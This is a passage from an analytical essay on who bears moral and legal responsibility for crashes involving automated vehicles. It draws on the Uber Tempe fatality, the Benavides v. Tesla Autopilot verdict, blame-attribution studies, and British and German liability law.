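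The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It was right to say "probably", for two reasons. The average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found falls within that range, but they often measured it from an alert, and Vasquez received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. An attentive operator might also have waited for the car to react, as some drivers in Victor's test-track study did.

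Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. In the ten months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so it had reason to think others were doing the same. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager without any experience in safety management.

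Uber also trained operators to look out for people crossing in the wrong place, using motorised dummies for practice. The company therefore expected operators to handle a situation that it had not designed its software to account for.

### One conviction

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

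Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. In a letter of March 2019, the county attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving her reasons. She returned the case to the original prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019) and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

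### Who had control in Tempe?

Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, and nothing blocked her view. But by Frankfurt's test she did not control the car in the last six seconds, because she was not prepared to intervene. That doesn't excuse her, since she lost control by choosing to look away. Nobody recorded whether she *felt* in control. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have persuaded her that the car could drive safely without her.

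The software controlled the car's movements from second to second, but Uber's engineers had limited how it could brake. Uber's managers were in command. They chose to put one operator in each car, to test without the Volvo's emergency braking, and not to watch the videos. None of them could have stopped the car that night, but their decisions affected every test drive. Arizona could have imposed conditions on Uber, but it had no process for approving tests with a person on board.

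Matthias's responsibility gap does not fit this crash well. Machine learning may have contributed to the misclassification, but people deliberately wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and delayed the braking. They could have predicted how those rules would affect someone crossing the road.

Elish's idea fits better. A newspaper column on the blog Memex compares Vasquez to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft. The comparison goes too far if it implies she was blameless, because she could have watched the road. But it is accurate about the punishment, since the only person criminally punished was the one with the least power to make the tests safer.

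### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the fault for another crash between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while bending down to look for his dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, was on. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

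Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (statement reproduced in Cases of Note's *Tesla must pay $242.6 million in damages*, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled drivers about it. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, explains that they called the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and because it did not monitor their attention adequately. The trial also examined whether Tesla's marketing suggested that the system could do more than it safely could.

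An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this driver was a plaintiff, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. They had not agreed to rely on Autopilot and could not have supervised it.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the verdict did not require him to pay.

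Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If the limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million in total instead of $243 million.

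Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had a false idea of how safe it was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling is known.

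The split of fault makes sense. McGee took his eyes off the road at high speed, which would have been reckless in any car. But drivers who trust automation are known to do this, and a manufacturer can design for it. The Miami jury could assign McGee 67 percent of the fault, whereas a criminal court cannot divide guilt by percentage.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the machine less when a human has also made a mistake. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

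Supervised driving often produces crashes in which both the software and the driver err. The software may miss a pedestrian, for example, and the driver may fail to correct it. The driver's lapse is easier to picture than a flaw in the code. Awad and colleagues therefore warned that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that legislators might need to set safety standards rather than leave them to the courts.

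The Miami verdict partly fits this pattern. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but it also punished Tesla severely. The experiment may predict first reactions better than it predicts verdicts, because its participants read a short description, while the jurors heard about two weeks of evidence on design and marketing.

In a 2022 study of human-automation cooperation, however, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that participants blamed the automation and its creators more for a crash it had caused than they blamed a human for a similar crash. The two studies are compatible if people blame the machine less when a human also made an error in the same crash. A manufacturer would then benefit from keeping a fallible supervisor in the car, even one who adds little safety.

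### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance to prevent both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives.

Some authorised cars will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, she is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities must take the matter up with the authorised entity. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and can lose her immunity if she does not take over in time after a request. On journeys without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

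The authorities can fine an entity or operator, order it to fix a problem, or suspend its permission. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. This offence addresses the kind of dispute that arose in California over what Cruise told officials about the woman its car had dragged.

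Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity. The Act treats a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor the car or the road in case they must intervene immediately. Uber gave Vasquez that task, and a level 2 driver has it too. The Act thus protects people who are allowed to look away, while the supervisor, who is most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, still has the ordinary duties of a driver. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself when it does not, which might prevent some misplaced trust.

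Most of this system is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, but it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026. On that timetable, private car owners cannot rely on the immunity yet.

### German keepers and manufacturers' promises

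German law separates paying for a crash from being to blame for it. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if she did nothing wrong, unless an extraordinary outside event caused them. Her compulsory insurance pays the victim. The Road Traffic Act caps this liability at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one crash, or €10 million if an automated driving function at level 3 or above caused the harm.

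The driver is also liable, unless she can show that she was not at fault. At level 3 the law requires her to take over when the system issues a takeover request, or when it is obvious from the circumstances that she must. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier, because it expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

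These rules answer part of Matthias's argument. A keeper is liable even if nobody could have predicted what the car would do, so victims can still receive compensation. The moral gap remains, because a keeper who pays for insurance has not explained why her car hit someone, and she probably can't.

Some manufacturers have promised to accept liability. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would take full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. Mercedes made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, provided drivers used it properly. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China.

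Such promises are most credible where the manufacturer controls the risk, as with parking, which is slow, and Drive Pilot, which worked only within tight limits. The promises also give the manufacturer a reason to keep those limits tight. But a manufacturer that promises to pay cannot take over a driver's criminal responsibility, and after a crash the two sides may disagree about whether the system was "used properly". The owner may depend on data that the manufacturer holds to settle that dispute.

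### Can liability make up for weak control?

Defenders of strong liability argue that it prevents crashes as well as compensating victims. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the Eleventh Circuit that product liability and punitive damages encourage companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Its members earn their living from such cases, but the reasoning is sound, though incomplete, because a manufacturer can improve every car it sells, while a supervisor can at best be more attentive in one.

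A manufacturer's financial incentive to prevent crashes depends on how courts divide damages. Suppose better driver monitoring would cost a manufacturer $50 million, a figure chosen for illustration, and prevent one crash like the one in Key Largo, for which the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. If the manufacturer had to pay the full amount, it would save money by installing the monitoring. If it had to pay only its 33 percent share, or $42.6 million, it would save money by letting the crash happen. Punitive damages make installing the monitoring the less expensive choice again.

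Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce answer that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association objects that it would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The first objection has some force, because a company that fears enormous verdicts might withhold a system that would save lives. The second is weaker for level 2 systems, because their safety depends on the driver's attention, which UN Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to monitor.

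A deeper objection is that liability comes too late. The Miami verdict came more than six years after Benavides died. Uber could already be sued if one of its test cars hurt somebody, but that did not lead it to keep a second operator or watch its videos. The threat of dismissal or prosecution did not keep Vasquez's eyes on the road either. Penalties work poorly against complacency because a complacent person does not expect a crash.

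Uber did make its tests safer after the crash. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away, and stopped delaying emergency braking. It also kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of Uber's radars and settling with Volvo which system's brake commands took priority. According to Uber's simulation, the revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. But Uber made these changes after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation, so nobody can say how much the fear of liability contributed.

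A regulator could have required most of these measures before the first test drive. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each application.
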